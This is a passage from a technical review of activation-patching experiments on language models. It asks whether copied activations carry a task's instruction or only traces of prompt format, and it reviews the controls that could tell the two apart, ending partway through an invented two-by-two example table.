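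The paper's ICLR 2025 version also describes a test without this problem. Every donor prompt contained a question about the main character's name, and every recipient prompt contained one about the season. Without patching, Pythia gave the right name an average probability of 0.85 and the right season 0.51. After a patch at layer 16, it gave the name of the recipient's character a probability of 0.69 and the season almost none.

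Variengien and Winsor compared these patched runs with ordinary runs on the recipient's stories followed by the donor's question. After the patch, the attention heads' direct contributions to the answer were about 11% weaker and the MLPs' were about 5% stronger, so the patched model seems to find the name in much the usual way. They also tried changing only the heads' attention to the story, using the attention patterns from the ordinary runs. This raised the name's probability to just 0.14, so the patched vector must do more than direct attention to the right word.

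### How widely request-patching works

The full study covers 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Variengien and Winsor kept the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model answered more than 70% of the prompts correctly. In 98 of them, the hybrid answer reached at least 70% of the usual probability at the best layer. On story questions with the uniform ending, the hybrid answer was strong at some layer between 40% and 80% of the way through every model that could do the task. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, the best layer was between 39 and 43 for every task.

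The clearest exception was pattern completion in the larger models. These prompts list pairs of random strings, then repeat the first half of one pair, and the model must supply the second half. Variengien and Winsor suggest that the task may be too simple, and large models too wide, for the usual division of labour. The task also has hardly any operator to move, because the request is itself a random string.

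Request-patching also worked when some prompts put the question before the story and others put it after, so the patched vector doesn't depend on the question's place in the prompt. This is good evidence against a purely positional explanation, though the questions were worded the same way in both layouts.

### Filling a gap and overriding a request

In request-patching, the recipient contains its own request, which the patch has to override. Other experiments use recipients that contain no instruction, so the patch supplies one. Copying "times" into "6 + 2 =", for example, is an override, because the plus sign remains in the prompt. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) instead uses "@", a sign with no fixed meaning. Its donors contain 60 worked examples that define "@", for instance as "copy the first number", and its recipients contain a single unsolved expression. Copying the vector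 at "=" from donor to recipient supplies the missing definition.

In the best-known filling experiments, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, 2023) study tasks that a model infers from examples, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". The donor prompt has the same examples but ends with a different word, such as "Plum". They save the vector at the final arrow after some layer and copy this "task vector" into a run on "Corn →" alone. The donor's answer would be a colour for plums, so an output of "Yellow" shows that the patch moved the task without the answer.

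Across 18 tasks and seven models, the patched model kept about 80–90% of the accuracy it had with examples in the prompt. Without examples or a patch, accuracy was 10–20%. Patching raised LLaMA 13B's accuracy at naming a country's capital from 17% to 84%, compared with 86% with examples. The best layer to patch was in the middle of every model.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. They first averaged each head's output at the last position over many prompts with examples of the same task. They then inserted these averages, one head at a time, into prompts whose examples had shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, they kept the 10 most effective of the model's 448 heads. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of their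 average outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_j^{\,t}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the chosen set of heads. Todd and colleagues add this vector to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the model, without removing what is already there. Because the vector is an average over many different inputs, it can't contain the answer to any particular one.

On six tasks, adding the function vector to prompts without examples raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures include only questions that the model gets right with ten examples. Adding the vector in late layers had a much smaller effect, as one would expect if the layers that follow still have to carry out the task. Function vectors also depend partly on the prompt template. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies this problem by comparing vectors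 from matching and mismatched templates.

A successful fill might still supply less than the full operator. For "name the capital", it could be enough to tell the model that the answer is a capital city, since the country in the prompt narrows the choice to one. Todd and colleagues tested this by building, for each function vector, a new vector that favours the same top 100 words to the same degree. The new vector reached 58.1% accuracy on capitals, against 83.2% for the original, but only 4.8% on opposites, against 48.2%. A list of likely answers can therefore replace much of the operator in one task and almost none of it in another.

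It is less settled what the vector contains when it works. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the donor prompt. If that is right, a task vector may resemble one blended example more than an abstract instruction. It would still be operator information as defined here if it produces the same operation on new operands.

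Both groups also tried overriding. Hendel and colleagues left examples of one task in the recipient and patched in the task vector for another. The last column below gives accuracy on the patched task when the three LLaMA models received neither examples nor a patch:

| Examples in the recipient | Task of the patched vector | Accuracy on the patched task | Accuracy without examples or patch |
|---|---|---|---|
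| next letter (a → b) | capital letter (a → A) | 77% | 0% |
| last item of a list | first item of a list | 78% | 77–96% |
| past tense (go → went) | "-ing" form (go → going) | 95% | 0% |

Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model's output depends mainly on the vector and that the examples have little effect. The first and third rows support this well. The second is weaker evidence because the LLaMA models usually give the first item of a list even without instructions, so a patch that only erased "last" could have produced the same result.

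Todd and colleagues report a similar case with words. They added the function vector for opposites to prompts of the form "The word x can be understood as a synonym for". GPT-J then produced the opposite of x within five tokens in 52.7% of cases, up from 2.4%. Asking for a synonym did little to block the vector, since the rate was about the same, 55.2%, with the neutral wording 'The word "x", means'.

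Unlike filling, overriding can fail because later layers read the original instruction again. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests prompts that forbid a particular word, replacing the last position's vector with the one from a run without the prohibition. At layers 0 to 17, this changes the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01, which the paper attributes to such rereading. In cases where the model had obeyed the prohibition, the patch raised the word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and by 0.38 at layer 27. However, a patch at the last layers replaces nearly everything that determines the output, so the late rise is little evidence about the instruction itself.

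A successful override is therefore better evidence than a successful fill that the model takes its operator from the patched position, because the model could have used the recipient prompt's own operator instead. A failed override is hard to interpret. Overriding is not always harder for the patched vector than filling. In request-patching, the recipient prompt already establishes that the model should answer a question about the story, so the vector only has to determine which question, whereas in a bare prompt such as "Corn →" it has to supply the whole task.

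### Language and concept in translation

The translation experiments of Dumas and colleagues are also overrides, since the recipient's five examples already establish the output language. In the experiment with "book" and "lemon" described earlier, the hybrid answer, "lemon" in Italian, led on average over 200 pairs from layer 12 to about layer 16. The experiment also shows that the patched instruction was not tied to the donor's German input, because the model had to translate a French word.

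Dumas and colleagues then moved the concept while keeping the recipient's language, using their start-layer patches at the word to be translated. With start layers from 0 to 15, the model gave "book" in Chinese with high probability. This alone doesn't show that the model represents the concept separately from language, because the patch might have moved the German word for "book", which the model then translated into Chinese.

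To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers averaged the vectors for "book" from five prompts with different input and output languages. The probability of "book" in Chinese went up. If each vector inseparably combined the concept with a language, the average should have been an incoherent mix. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement didn't come just from using more prompts. Averaging across languages also helped in several other models, including Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B. This is strong evidence that the concept can move without its language, at least for simple nouns.

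Whether the language or the concept reaches the last position first may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order in multilingual factual recall, with the concept arriving first. In a task like that, a patch at the last position would never move the language without the concept, so the hybrid answer would not appear.

### Moving an algorithm

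In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) extended these tests to answers of many tokens by using computer programs. They paired prompts for different checks in different programming languages. For example, the donor might be a prompt for C++ code that checks whether a word is a palindrome, and the recipient a prompt for Python code that checks whether a word has duplicate characters. They searched for attention heads whose outputs, when copied from the donor to the recipient at the last position, make the model start writing the palindrome check in Python. The search rewards only tokens that fit the recipient's language, so it can't succeed by copying the start of the donor's program.

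They found 122 such heads in layers 28 to 55 of the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In a second test, they took the summed output of these heads from Python programs that were about to begin a new step and inserted it into unfinished C++ code. The model carried out the donor's step in up to 96% of cases, and in about 87% on average when the output came from the indentation token, three tokens before the step begins. The scoring was generous, since a Claude model judged the results and partial implementations counted as successes. This test is also probably closer to filling than to overriding, because the unfinished code seems to leave the next step open.

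Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, replaced much more of the run, and the instruction separated much less cleanly from its material. The KV cache stores the keys and values that attention reads from each prompt token, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for every new token it writes. The researchers replaced the recipient's cached states with a donor's at every prompt position, in every layer from a cutoff upward. The layers below the cutoff and the part of the answer already written kept the recipient's states.

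Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues' benchmark has 90 programming problems, each in two versions that require different algorithms. In one example with Qwen3-4B, the recipient prompt is a request to sort points by distance from the origin using merge sort, and the donor prompt is a request to sort email addresses by domain using bubble sort. They made the replacement from layer 12 upward, after the model had written 15 tokens. The model switched to bubble sort, but it also tried to split the points at an "@" sign to find their email domains. A clean hybrid would have used bubble sort to sort the points by distance. The function kept the name `sort_points_by_distance`, though the model had probably written that before the replacement.

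The donor's material affected the output even when the algorithms matched. When the donor prompt was to sort colours by brightness using merge sort, the model wrote a merge sort for the points but compared them by brightness. We would expect this from a method that replaces the activations at all the prompt positions, because the recipient's material is then available only through the lower layers and the text already written.

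In other runs, the instruction separated more cleanly from its material. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues report that models often passed the recipient's tests while using the donor's algorithm, which is the program equivalent of a hybrid answer. Their score checks only whether the code uses the algorithm the recipient asked for, so it doesn't measure how often the replacement algorithm came from the donor. For instance, when the donor contained only filler text, Qwen3-4B solved a merge-sort problem with Python's built-in sorting function.

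### Task vectors across model families

The original studies of task vectors and function vectors used few models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested the two methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and 11 tasks. All of these tests were fills, with no examples in the recipient. The table gives the share of combinations of model and task in which the best patch reached a given fraction of the accuracy with five examples:

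| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic because Da Silva and colleagues chose the best layer for each combination. For the "best settings" row, they also chose the best number of heads and vector strength. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters, but function vectors showed almost no pattern across models.

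In Mistral-v0.3 7B, the function vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Translating from English into another language tended to need more heads than translating into English. These results contradict the idea that a handful of heads is always enough to carry the task.

These models can do the tasks when given examples, so the failures don't show that they lack operator information. The information may be spread over more heads, layers or positions than one vector at one position can replace. But a method that fails this often can't establish where a model holds an operator without a separate test on that model. This objection applies less directly to the request-patching results, because they involve stated questions and whole residual-stream vectors, but the 18 models that Variengien and Winsor tested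 come from only four families, all released by 2023.

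## How can prompt format pass for operator information?

Changing a prompt's operator usually changes other things too. A question about a product may be longer than one about a sum, use different words, follow different examples or lead to a different kind of answer. Prompt format is everything about the wording and layout that can change while the operator and operands stay the same. A vector copied from the donor carries traces of this format along with the operator. Looking for the hybrid answer helps avoid mistaking a finished answer for an operator, but it is less useful for ruling out format, because the donor's format can raise the hybrid answer's score without supplying any operator.

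### When the wording doesn't line up

Suppose the recipient prompt is "What is the sum of 6 and 2?", the donor prompt is "How much is 7 times 3?", and the model uses one token for each word or number. The fourth token is "sum" in the recipient but "7" in the donor, so a patch at the fourth position replaces the recipient's operator with a number. A patch at the sixth position replaces the 6 with a 3, and the model may answer 5. The output changes in both cases. A curve that records only the size of the change could make the fourth position look like the place where the model holds the operator.

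Padding the shorter prompt makes the positions match, but it also changes the prompt's format. In *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with and without a worked example, replacing the missing example with white space and the marker that begins every prompt. They chose this padding because the model solved more problems with it than with the other kinds they tried.

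A patch at the last position needs no alignment, but the vector there also contains information about the prompt's wording. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) made ten copies of each word problem that differed in a single digit. Merin took the vector at the last position of each copy, subtracted the average of the ten, and trained a probe on what remained. In Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers up to four times, the probe identified the digit 92–97% of the time, against 10% by chance. It identified a colour word in an added, irrelevant sentence 99–100% of the time.

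These traces are easy to overlook, because an ordinary probe, which takes one prompt at a time, got only 15–23% of the digits right. They are present whether or not the model uses them, and patching the whole vector moves all of them. Some of the difference between a "sum" vector and a "times" vector at the last position is probably a trace of the same kind as the colour word's.

### A digit, a word or a new line

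After the recipient prompt "Six plus two is", the model's likely next token is a word, whereas after the donor prompt "7 × 3 =" it is a number in digits. If the copied vector carries only the digit format, the token 12 (6 × 2) becomes much more likely, but so do 8, 10, 21 and 17. A plot of 12 alone would look as if the patch had transferred the operator. The same thing can happen when the model would normally begin its answer with a new line, because any patch that makes it answer at once makes every number more likely.

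Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, shows that patching can transfer the expected type of answer on its own. The prompts gave four worked examples that matched names with sports, such as Tim with basketball. Kim replaced the output of a late MLP at the last position with its output from another prompt. When the other prompt also matched names with sports, the patched model kept on average 114% of the benefit of the examples. When it matched names with foods, the model kept 0.9%. Kim concludes that these MLPs carry the type of task and not the individual pairs. The type of answer is a good part of the operator when the tasks involve sports and foods, but it can't distinguish plus from times, because both give numbers.

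The set of possible answers can also greatly affect accuracy. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, studied classification tasks, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Some attention heads in Llama 3 8B promote all the labels, and others promote the right label over the wrong ones. Removing the top 3% of the first kind reduced the share of outputs that were labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of the second kind lowered accuracy by about 30%, but the model still nearly always answered with a label.

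Yang and colleagues then added the outputs of the label-promoting heads to prompts without examples, which raised accuracy to about the level that examples give. As with the function vector for capitals, a patch that improves accuracy here may supply only the list of possible answers.

The expected type of answer doesn't always move with the vector, though. Feucht and colleagues patched between plain additions and questions about months. When the donor was "5 + 9" and the recipient was a month question, the model answered February, the fourteenth month counting from January. The donor supplied the sum, but the recipient still determined that the answer should be a month. They also patched from questions about hours into additions and were surprised that this already worked well at layer 16. They suggest that the hour questions transfer so easily because they contain numbers written as digits.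 If so, the donor's notation can shift the layer at which a curve rises.

### Patterns carried over from worked examples

A donor prompt such as "5 × 2 = 10. 7 × 3 =" contains an operator, but also a pattern in which a number in digits follows the equals sign. If the recipient prompt is just "6 + 2 =", a patch may transfer this pattern without transferring the multiplication operator.

Polyakov and colleagues measured how much such patterns matter, using problems with three numbers, such as "1 + 3 + 4 = 8. 6 + 6 + 3 =". They kept only problems that the model solved with the example and failed without it. They then copied the output of one MLP or attention layer at a time from the run with the example into the run without it. The patching effect is the resulting change in the logit difference between the right answer and the model's original wrong one. In Pythia-12B, a 36-layer model, it was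 especially large for the first layer's MLP at the example's result, here the 8. They changed that result in several ways:

| Result in the example | Patching effect, first MLP | Accuracy on the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (correct) | 3.16 | 100% |
| 15 (wrong number) | 2.53 | 37.4% |
| "eight" (right number, different notation) | 1.53 | 30.6% |
| "fifteen" (wrong in both respects) | 1.38 | 29.2% |
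| a random word or letter, such as "beta" | 0.71 | 0% |

The 100% follows from how the problems were selected. Changing the notation reduced the patching effect by 1.63, while changing the value reduced it by only 0.63. The two changes differed by only seven percentage points in accuracy. The model also often answered in the wrong notation after "eight", so some of its errors may have been in notation rather than arithmetic.

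Replacing the example's three numbers with random words, as in "alpha + house + x = 8", mattered much less. The patching effects at those positions fell by 0.15 to 0.40, and accuracy was 69.4%. MPT-7B, another open model, gave a similar ranking, though its largest effect was in the second layer's MLP. For OPT-6.7B, Polyakov and colleagues traced how information flowed instead of corrupting the examples. They found that layers up to about 12–19 process the example's result and pass the information to the final equals sign. None of these tests swapped the operator in the example, so they show that notation matters a lot but not whether it matters more or less than the operator.

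Polyakov and colleagues patched the whole residual stream between two prompts that contained the same question with the same operator. The prompts differed only in that the donor had an example before the question. The effect was strong at the example's result in the early layers and moved to the last position in later layers. This difference in format therefore produced curves that cross just as they would if information about the operator had moved from one position to the other.

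They also built function vectors by averaging over examples with different operations, including addition and multiplication, so each vector was unlikely to specify any one operation. When the prompt had no example, adding such a vector raised Pythia-12B's accuracy on problems with numbers in digits from 48.6% to 64.3%, the same as with an example. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 55.0%, compared with 76.7% with an example. If a researcher had built the vector from multiplication examples alone and tested it on multiplication problems, a similar gain would have looked like evidence that the vector carried the operator "times".

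### Products are usually larger than sums

Two numbers drawn at random from 2 to 9 have an average sum of 11 and an average product of about 30. A vector that only makes large answers more likely can therefore favour multiplication. With "7 × 9 =" as the donor and "6 + 8 =" as the recipient, the hybrid answer is 48 and the recipient's own answer is 14. Such a vector would raise the logit of 48 and lower that of 14, so the difference between them would change as if the operator had moved. It would also raise the logits of 47 and 52, which a plot of the four usual candidates would not show. The experiments by Stolfo and colleagues that swap "sum" and "product" have the same weakness.

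Models seem to represent the rough size of an answer partly separately from its exact value. According to *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, MLP layers mainly approximate the answer's size, while attention layers mainly determine properties such as whether it is odd or even. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar division in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, where some pathways estimate the size of a sum and others work out its last digit.

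An intervention can also change the rough size of an answer without changing its other digits. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues copied the activity of neurons that handle the hundreds digit from one addition to another in Llama 3 8B. For example, the donor might be 123 + 562 = 685 and the recipient 123 + 456 = 579. The average probability of the answer that combines the donor's hundreds digit with the recipient's other digits, 679 in this example, rose from 0.23% to 45.79%. Both prompts were additions, so this result doesn't measure how much the size of the answer contributes to an operator curve.

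A vector can also favour one operation whatever the prompt contains. Merin examined problems in which a model adds or subtracts two digits and writes down the result. In additions, let $D_+$ be how much more of the variation between vectors the sum explains than the difference does. In subtractions, let $D_-$ be how much more the difference explains than the sum. Merin's score is their average:

$$I = \frac{D_+ + D_-}{2}$$

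If the vectors favour differences by the same amount $c$ whatever the operator, then $D_+ = -c$ and $D_- = c$, and the score is 0. Merin found that, three or more tokens before the result, the difference explained more than the sum in both kinds of problem. A researcher who tested only subtractions could have taken this for evidence of "minus". The score was still well above zero three tokens before the result, so these vectors may also reflect the operation to some degree, and Merin classes the finding as unclear.

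### A layer curve from style alone

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, patched between prompts that make the same request in different styles. They had GPT-4 rewrite real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways. One version contained more hedges, tag questions and words like "we", features linguists associate with women's language. The other was more direct. For example, the direct version of one request begins "Write a cover letter for a UK Tourist Visa", while the other begins "Could you possibly help us out by drafting a cover letter".

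They ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model with 28 layers, on the hedged version and replaced its activations with those from the direct version, one layer at a time. To measure how far this moved the prediction of the next token, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the vocabulary, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

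The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If one run gives 8 a probability of 90% and 12 a probability of 10%, and another run gives the reverse, the divergence is about 1.76 nats.

Over 1,034 pairs, the mean divergence was between about 6.4 and 6.6 in layers 0 to 7, then fell to 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. These values are large, since the divergence would be 6.5 nats if the patched model were certain of a token that it normally gives a probability of 0.15%. The curve starts high and falls, much like those that Pola and Balasubramanian obtained by patching the word that names the requested item, even though the two prompts here are supposed to make the same request.

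The curve is weaker evidence about style than it looks. The standard deviations for the top layers are between 3.4 and 3.7, so pairs differed widely, and the order of the first eight layers probably means little. Many of the paired prompts have very different lengths, and the paper doesn't explain how their positions were matched. It also has no comparison between two prompts in the same style, so we can't tell how much of the KL divergence comes from style and how much from disrupting the run.

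Some pairs may not contain the same request. In one pair, the user asks for guidance on writing to a professor in the hedged version, but only states a need to email the professor in the direct version. In operator experiments, a smooth curve over a thousand pairs can therefore come from wording, misalignment, a slightly different request, or a mixture of these.

### Does a task have the same vector in every format?

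In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested seven tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or plural, each written as open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions. In four Llama and Qwen models, they picked attention heads by their effect on the answer, much as Todd and colleagues had done, and made a function vector for each prompt.

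Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, the function vectors for the same task in open and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles. Vectors from the same question type had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, apparently with all seven tasks included. The format therefore seems to determine the direction of a function vector more than the task does. This was still true when the multiple-choice prompts called for a word instead of a letter, so the type of answer can't be the whole explanation.

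Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads whose output stays constant across formats. They recorded each head's output on 1,050 prompts and checked whether the outputs were more similar for prompts with the same task. They then compared the heads that did best on this measure with the heads that cause the behaviour. The two top-five lists had no heads in common in any of the four models, and the top-twenty lists shared at most four. Both groups are in similar layers, so it would be hard to tell them apart from a layer curve.

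The summed outputs of the constant heads are called concept vectors. To compare the two kinds of vector, the team used a prompt that mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French and ended with "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B gave the beginning of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. They then added vectors for the opposites task. The table shows which tokens gained most, in percentage points:

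| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| open questions in French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet" and "mild". The French function vector thus made French tokens more likely, while the multiple-choice one mainly made a bracket more likely. The concept vectors had much the same effect whatever their source. But they were generally weaker and did almost nothing in prompts without examples, so they can strengthen a task that the prompt already contains but apparently can't introduce one.

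Function vectors still count as operator information within a format. But patching picks out heads by their effect on the output, and in these models it missed the heads whose representation of the task depended least on format. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) found that written instructions and worked examples don't produce a common function vector either.

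### Exchanging the formats

Opiełka and colleagues also patched between formats in both directions. When they copied head outputs from multiple-choice prompts into open English ones, the most effective head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. In the opposite direction, the largest effect was 0.02. They conclude that the same heads drive the task in every format, because some heads ranked near the top in all six combinations. The rankings are reasonable evidence about which heads matter, but an effect of 0.02 is very small. A researcher who patched in only one direction would have reported a portable operator or found almost nothing, depending on the direction.

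Prompt format can change how strongly patching restores an answer or which pathway patching reveals. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares open and multiple-choice questions about images in Qwen3-VL-4B. For questions about where objects are or how they relate to each other, the format changed the strength of the restoration but not the main pathway. For object recognition, multiple-choice questions shifted the main pathway towards one that runs through the text.

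An operator curve should therefore count as evidence of operator information only if it keeps its shape when the donor and recipient formats are swapped. For arithmetic, a researcher could first copy activations from "7 × 3 =" into "What is the sum of 6 and 2? Answer:", and then from "What is the product of 7 and 3? Answer:" into "6 + 2 =". The hybrid answer is 12 both times, because 6 × 2 = 12. Its curve may be higher in one direction, but it should rise and fall at about the same layers and stay above the curves for other numbers. If 12 rises only when the donor is written in symbols, the patch may have moved "write digits" instead of "times". Request-patching passed a limited version of this test, with questions placed before or after the story. Swapping the formats doesn't remove the effect of answer size, because a product is usually larger than a sum in either format, so the curve for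 12 must also be higher than those for 11 and 13.

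## Which controls separate the operator from the format?

A control repeats the patch with a different donor, position or direction, chosen so that one rival explanation still applies but the operator explanation doesn't. If the output changes as much as it does under the main patch, the rival explanation is enough to account for the change. The main patch is again from "7 × 3 =" into "6 + 2 =", with 12 (6 × 2) as the hybrid answer.

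| Control | Patch | What it holds fixed | What it means if the patch works as well as the main one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-prompt | "6 + 2 =" into itself | everything | the patching code disturbs the run |
| Same-computation | "What is the sum of 7 and 3? Answer:" into "6 + 2 =" | the recipient's operator | wording, layout or the donor's numbers cause the rise |
| Same-answer | "30 − 9 =" into "6 + 2 =" | the main donor's answer, 21 | the rise follows the answer or its size |
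| Norm-matched random vector | a random vector of matching length into "6 + 2 =" | the size of the change | any change this large has the effect |
| Unrelated donor | "The capital of France is" into "6 + 2 =" | only that the vector comes from a real prompt | any foreign vector has the effect |
| Wrong position | "7 × 3 =" into "6 + 2 =", at another token | the donor and the layer | the operator isn't specific to the chosen position |
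| Reverse direction | "6 + 2 =" into "7 × 3 =" | the pair of prompts | the operator moves both ways (here 10 should rise) |

Success in the last row is evidence for the operator. The same-prompt control should have no effect. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026), which tries to move activations between two models, reports that the receiving model scores 0.0884 both without a patch and with its own activations written back.

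A same-answer donor can share its answer with either the main donor or the recipient. The one in the table shares the main donor's answer. An example of the other kind is "4 × 2 =" with the recipient "6 + 2 =", since both equal 8. The model still outputs 8 if this patch moves only the finished answer, but outputs 12 (6 × 2) if it moves the operator, so more outputs of 12 are evidence that the patch moved the operator.

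A wrong-position patch is useful only if the position could hold the operator. The vector at "6" can't, because the operator sign comes after it. In "What is the sum of 6 and 2? Answer:", the question mark would be a reasonable position to use. When a patch covers only a few attention heads, researchers can also patch an equal number of randomly chosen heads at the same positions, as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does.

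### Random vectors and unrelated donors

A random control can match the norm, or length, of a vector in two ways. The first replaces the recipient's vector with a random vector as long as the donor's. The second, used in *RouteVerify* (2026), keeps the recipient's vector and adds a random change as large as the one the donor makes. Suppose the donor's and recipient's vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9. The distance between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.9} \approx 0.45$. A random vector of length 1 will be nearly at right angles to both, at a distance of about 1.41, so swapping it in changes the recipient's vector about three times as much as the donor does. A change that large may wreck the run, and the donor's vector would then easily outperform the control.

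Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used the first kind of match but varied how random the vector was. They had Llama 3.1 8B write out its reasoning (a chain of thought) for school maths problems, then copied the vector at one reasoning token into the last position of a run that asked for the answer alone. Without a patch, that run was right 8.7% of the time. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one of the many possible patches gave the right answer.

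For the control, they took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and turned each vector $h$ away from its original direction:

$$\tilde{h} = \lVert h \rVert \left( \alpha \hat{h} + \sqrt{1 - \alpha^2}\, \hat{u} \right)$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the original direction, $\hat{u}$ is a random direction at right angles to it, and $\alpha$ is the cosine similarity between the new vector and $\hat{h}$.

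| Similarity to the original vector | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that still give the right answer | 100% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

The steady decline is better evidence than a single comparison with noise because it shows that success depends on how much of the original direction is left. The last column shows that about a fifth of the successes needed nothing from the donor. That figure doesn't measure how often random patches work in general, since easy problems are probably overrepresented among the successful patches.

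For an operator, the trouble is that rotation destroys everything in the vector at once, including the traces of format. *RouteVerify* warns that a weaker random effect does not exclude some other structured influence, and format is structured. Combining the two designs would help a little. With $d = h(D) - h(R)$ as the difference between donor and recipient, one could rotate only $d$:

$$\tilde{h} = h(R) + \lVert d \rVert \left( \alpha \hat{d} + \sqrt{1 - \alpha^2}\, \hat{u} \right)$$

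At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary patch, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is a random change of the same size. Whatever the two prompts have in common stays the same for every $\alpha$.

Patching from an unrelated donor is a stricter test than patching in noise, because the model really produces the donor's activations. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tried both in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, using 32 word problems and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. They copied the outputs of selected attention heads from a run with written reasoning into a run that answers directly, at the token where the answer begins. They then measured how far the patched prediction was from the reasoning run's prediction, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence with a maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The divergence was 0.3865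 without a patch and 0.2415 with heads from the same problem. Donors from a randomly chosen other problem also lowered it, though by less, and random activations did not reproduce the improvement.

Dura and colleagues conclude that the heads carry partly reusable support for reasoning. That may be true, but a general signal such as "state a number now" would also transfer between problems. The unrelated donors also differ in their operations. For example, one addition problem had a subtraction problem as its donor. Sorting the pairs by whether their operations match would make this a test of the operator, although 32 problems are too few for a precise result.

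Whether a donor is a control also depends on the claim. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses donors with the same rule but entirely different tokens as controls, and requires the main patch to outperform them. For a claim about operators, patching from these donors is the main test, and it should succeed because the donors still share the rule.

### Why the two directions can disagree

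In a hypothetical example, the prompts are "6 + 2 =" and "6 × 2 =", and the score is the logit of 12 minus the logit of 8. The score is −7 for the addition and +7 for the multiplication. Copying the "times" vector into the addition raises the score to −1, an effect of 6. Copying the "plus" vector into the multiplication lowers it to +3, an effect of 4.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) explains such gaps by splitting the total effect, here 14, into three parts:

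$$14 = 6 + 10 + (-2)$$

The 6 is the effect of changing only the vector. The 10 is the effect of changing everything except the vector (from −7 to +3). The −2 is the interaction between these two changes. The effect in the reverse direction is the vector's effect plus the interaction, 6 − 2 = 4, so a single patching score can include the whole interaction with no way to detect it from that score.

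A positive interaction means the rest of the model amplifies the vector's effect. We would expect a negative interaction, as here, if the vector and the rest of the model can partly substitute for each other, for instance because later layers read the times sign again. Neither 6 nor 4 is the true effect, and averaging them to 5 would hide the difference.

### Crossing the operator with the format

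The most useful controls combine into a two-by-two design. For the recipient "6 + 2 =", the four donors are:

| | Recipient's format | Different format |
|---|---|---|
| **Recipient's operator** | "7 + 3 =" | "What is the sum of 7 and 3? Answer:" |
| **Different operator** | "7 × 3 =" | "What is the product of 7 and 3? Answer:" |

Let $S(o, f)$ be the rise in the log-probability of 12 after a patch from a donor with operator $o$ and format $f$. The operator's effect in that format is

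$$E_f = S(\times, f) - S(+, f)$$

that is, the effect of a different-operator donor minus the effect of a same-operator donor in the same format. Suppose the results, in nats, are as follows (these numbers are invented):

| Donor's format | "Times" donor | "Plus" donor | Difference, $E_f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| symbols | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| words | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

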